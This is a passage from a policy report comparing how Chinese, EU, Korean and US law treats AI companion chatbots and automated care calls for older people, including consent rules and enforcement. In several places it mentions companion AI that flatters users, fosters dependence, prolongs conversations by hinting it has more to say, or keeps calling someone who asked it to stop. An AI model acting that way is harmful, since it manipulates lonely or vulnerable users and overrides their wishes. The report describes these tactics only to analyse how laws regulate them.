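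The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also focused on young people. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) describes the inquiry as a study of use by children and teenagers. But the FTC also asked how much time each age group spends with the chatbots, so the answers could include useful data on older users, although none of the seven companies makes ElliQ or a care call.

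### China: rules on dependence, and an article on older users

China has the most detailed rules. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services to the public that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a full Japanese translation). Customer service, work assistants and similar tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

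The measures do not exempt publicly funded services. They very probably cover a talking doll that keeps someone company, but might not cover a call that only asks about meals and medication. The measures also encourage providers to expand companionship services for older people.

Several articles address problems that American laws leave alone for adults:

- **Engagement:** providers must not make replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence a goal of the service (Article 10). Article 8 bans flattering users to excess and inducing dependence in ways that damage their real relationships.
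- **Emergencies:** providers must ask for necessary information such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. If someone shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and inform that contact (Articles 12 and 13).
- **Older users:** providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, warn them prominently about safety risks and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help (Article 15).
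- **Reminders:** providers must make clear that the user is talking to AI, remind anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence, and mention the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).
- **Endings:** when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct them by prolonging the conversation (Article 19). Providers must announce in advance that a service is closing, or promptly if advance notice is impossible (Article 20).

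Article 19 would probably ban the tactic, tested by De Freitas and colleagues, of a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say. The two-hour reminder would have much less effect, because neither a care call nor typical use of ElliQ would normally trigger it.

The draft published in December 2025 barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives or particular acquaintances, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. The final measures ban virtual relatives only for minors. A company can therefore sell a 78-year-old a "grandchild" doll, or a chatbot that imitates her dead husband, provided it follows the other rules. The draft's provision on emergency contacts was specifically for older users, but the final version covers everyone.

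Regulators may find the ban on inducing dependence hard to apply. A company that rewards its software for longer calls can say it aims to satisfy customers. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan pointed out in 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that no numerical standard defines when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires human intervention. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose considering mental condition as well. That seems sensible, since a healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a 55-year-old with early dementia.

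### The European Union: a high bar for harm

The EU's AI Act applies to services such as Madrid's PALOMA and Finland's Aapo. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers those who use a system as well as those who sell it, so a council could break it.

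A regulator would not need to prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour if the service had that effect. But significant harm is a high threshold, and a service that stretched a widow's daily call from four minutes to nine would be unlikely to meet it. The case would be stronger if she stopped seeing her friends and became ill. The regulator would still have to show that the service exploited her age or another listed vulnerability, and loneliness itself is not listed.

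Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that providers should take age and disability into account when a system is intended for vulnerable groups. A company that phones people over 75 therefore shouldn't assume that they will recognise a synthetic voice. Providers must give this information no later than the first interaction, but the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat it for a person who forgets.

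National authorities enforce both rules against companies. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for a failure to disclose. Each country decides to what extent it will fine public authorities.

### South Korea: notice in advance

South Korea has more automated care calls than most countries, but its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires little of them. Companies that offer products based on generative AI must notify users of this in advance. The rule covers CareCall, and the explanation local officials give at sign-up probably satisfies it if it is clear.

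The Act imposes heavier duties, including risk management and human oversight, on "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as healthcare and decisions about eligibility for public services. A friendly call that passes alerts to a welfare officer probably isn't high-impact, but it might be if the council used the answers to decide who qualifies for home care. The Act doesn't limit how often a chatbot calls, nor does it limit engagement-driven design.

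The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to notify users, but it promised a grace period of at least a year first.

### US phone calls need consent

The American law that matters most to automated care calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally bans calls that use an artificial or recorded voice unless the person called has given prior express consent. It specifically protects mobile phones and lines to patients' or guests' rooms in hospitals and homes for older people, and has separate rules for residential landlines. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act.

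Spoken consent is enough for a call that sells nothing, but the person called must give it. A daughter who arranges calls for her mother may be able to pass on her mother's consent but can't simply substitute her own. People can sue for $500 per illegal call, so two calls a week for 12 weeks without consent could cost a provider $12,000 per person, not counting retries.

FCC rules adopted in 2020 allow non-commercial callers to make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. A charity could check on someone once a month without consent, but twice-weekly calls would exceed the limit. Emergency calls are also exempt from the consent requirement, but a routine question about sleep is unlikely to qualify.

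A publicly funded caller may still need consent. In 2020, the FCC said the ban covers local governments and contractors but not state agencies on official business. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a provider would be wise to get consent in every case.

In the United States, people can also withdraw consent in any reasonable way. The Korean woman who told CareCall to stop and then hung up on its next four calls would probably have withdrawn hers under this rule. A provider that relies on a language model has to make sure the model treats "stop calling me" as an instruction, not a topic of conversation.

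### Limits on contact and engagement for adults

None of these laws limits how many calls or messages a service can send to an adult who has agreed to receive them. Only China directly bans making dependence a goal of a service for adults.

| Law | Could it cover a publicly funded call or robot? | Limit on proactive contact with adults | Limit on engagement-driven design for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
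| New York | Yes, if it has memory and asks about feelings | None | None |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, if it can sustain a relationship | None | None |
| California, SB 1119 (main duties from July 2027) | Rarely, if it admits only adults | Notifications off by default if ages are unknown | Several, if ages are unknown |
| China | Yes, if it offers continuing emotional interaction | None | Bans dependence as a goal and obstructing exit |
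| European Union | Yes | None | Only if it exploits a vulnerability and risks significant harm |
| South Korea | Yes, if it uses generative AI | None | None |
| US phone rules | Yes, with exceptions for some public callers | Consent, or three non-commercial landline calls in 30 days | None |

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and attributes the difference to how each country views users. 辛 argues that American lawmakers let adults decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and try to protect their relationships with other people.

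The Chinese approach seems better suited to a lonely person whose dependence grows gradually. It also reduces privacy, because the provider has to monitor conversations for signs of dependence to know whom to remind. An older user may reasonably prefer an occasional unwanted reminder to having an emergency contact told that she was in distress, but the measures don't let her choose.

### Enforcement so far

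Chinese authorities have acted fastest, mainly against sexual content and weak protection of minors. In May 2026, before the measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores after an investigation by 南都N视频. Shanghai's regulator has removed about 14,000 AI characters and other agents for breaking rules.

Large companies also withdrew features on their own. Doubao, one of the assistants that older people in Guangzhou used for company, closed its custom AI characters on 15 July, 12 days after announcing the change. Some users of these services wrote online that they were heartbroken. Doubao called the closure a product adjustment, but Zhang thinks the companies closed all user-created characters because they could not check every one. The rule was meant to prevent harmful attachments, so it may have ended some harmless ones at short notice too.

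The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) if it has damaged someone's life or health. Regulators can also order the service to stop, which would be a much greater threat to a large company.

Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, under privacy law rather than the AI Act. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no adequate age checks.

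Neither New York's law nor SB 243 appears to have led to any publicly known enforcement action over an older user. The federal government could challenge these state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

In the biggest American case, several states began investigating Character.AI's developer after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company has since gone bankrupt. Forty-two attorneys general opposed its plan to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December, according to the California Attorney General's November 2026 release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*.

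The attorneys general stressed the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, but there are about 19 million others. SB 243 has no provision on selling conversations. China's measures forbid providers from passing them to a third party without the user's clear consent, unless another law allows it. Without such a rule, a company's creditors could treat what an older person has confided to a companion over the years as an asset.
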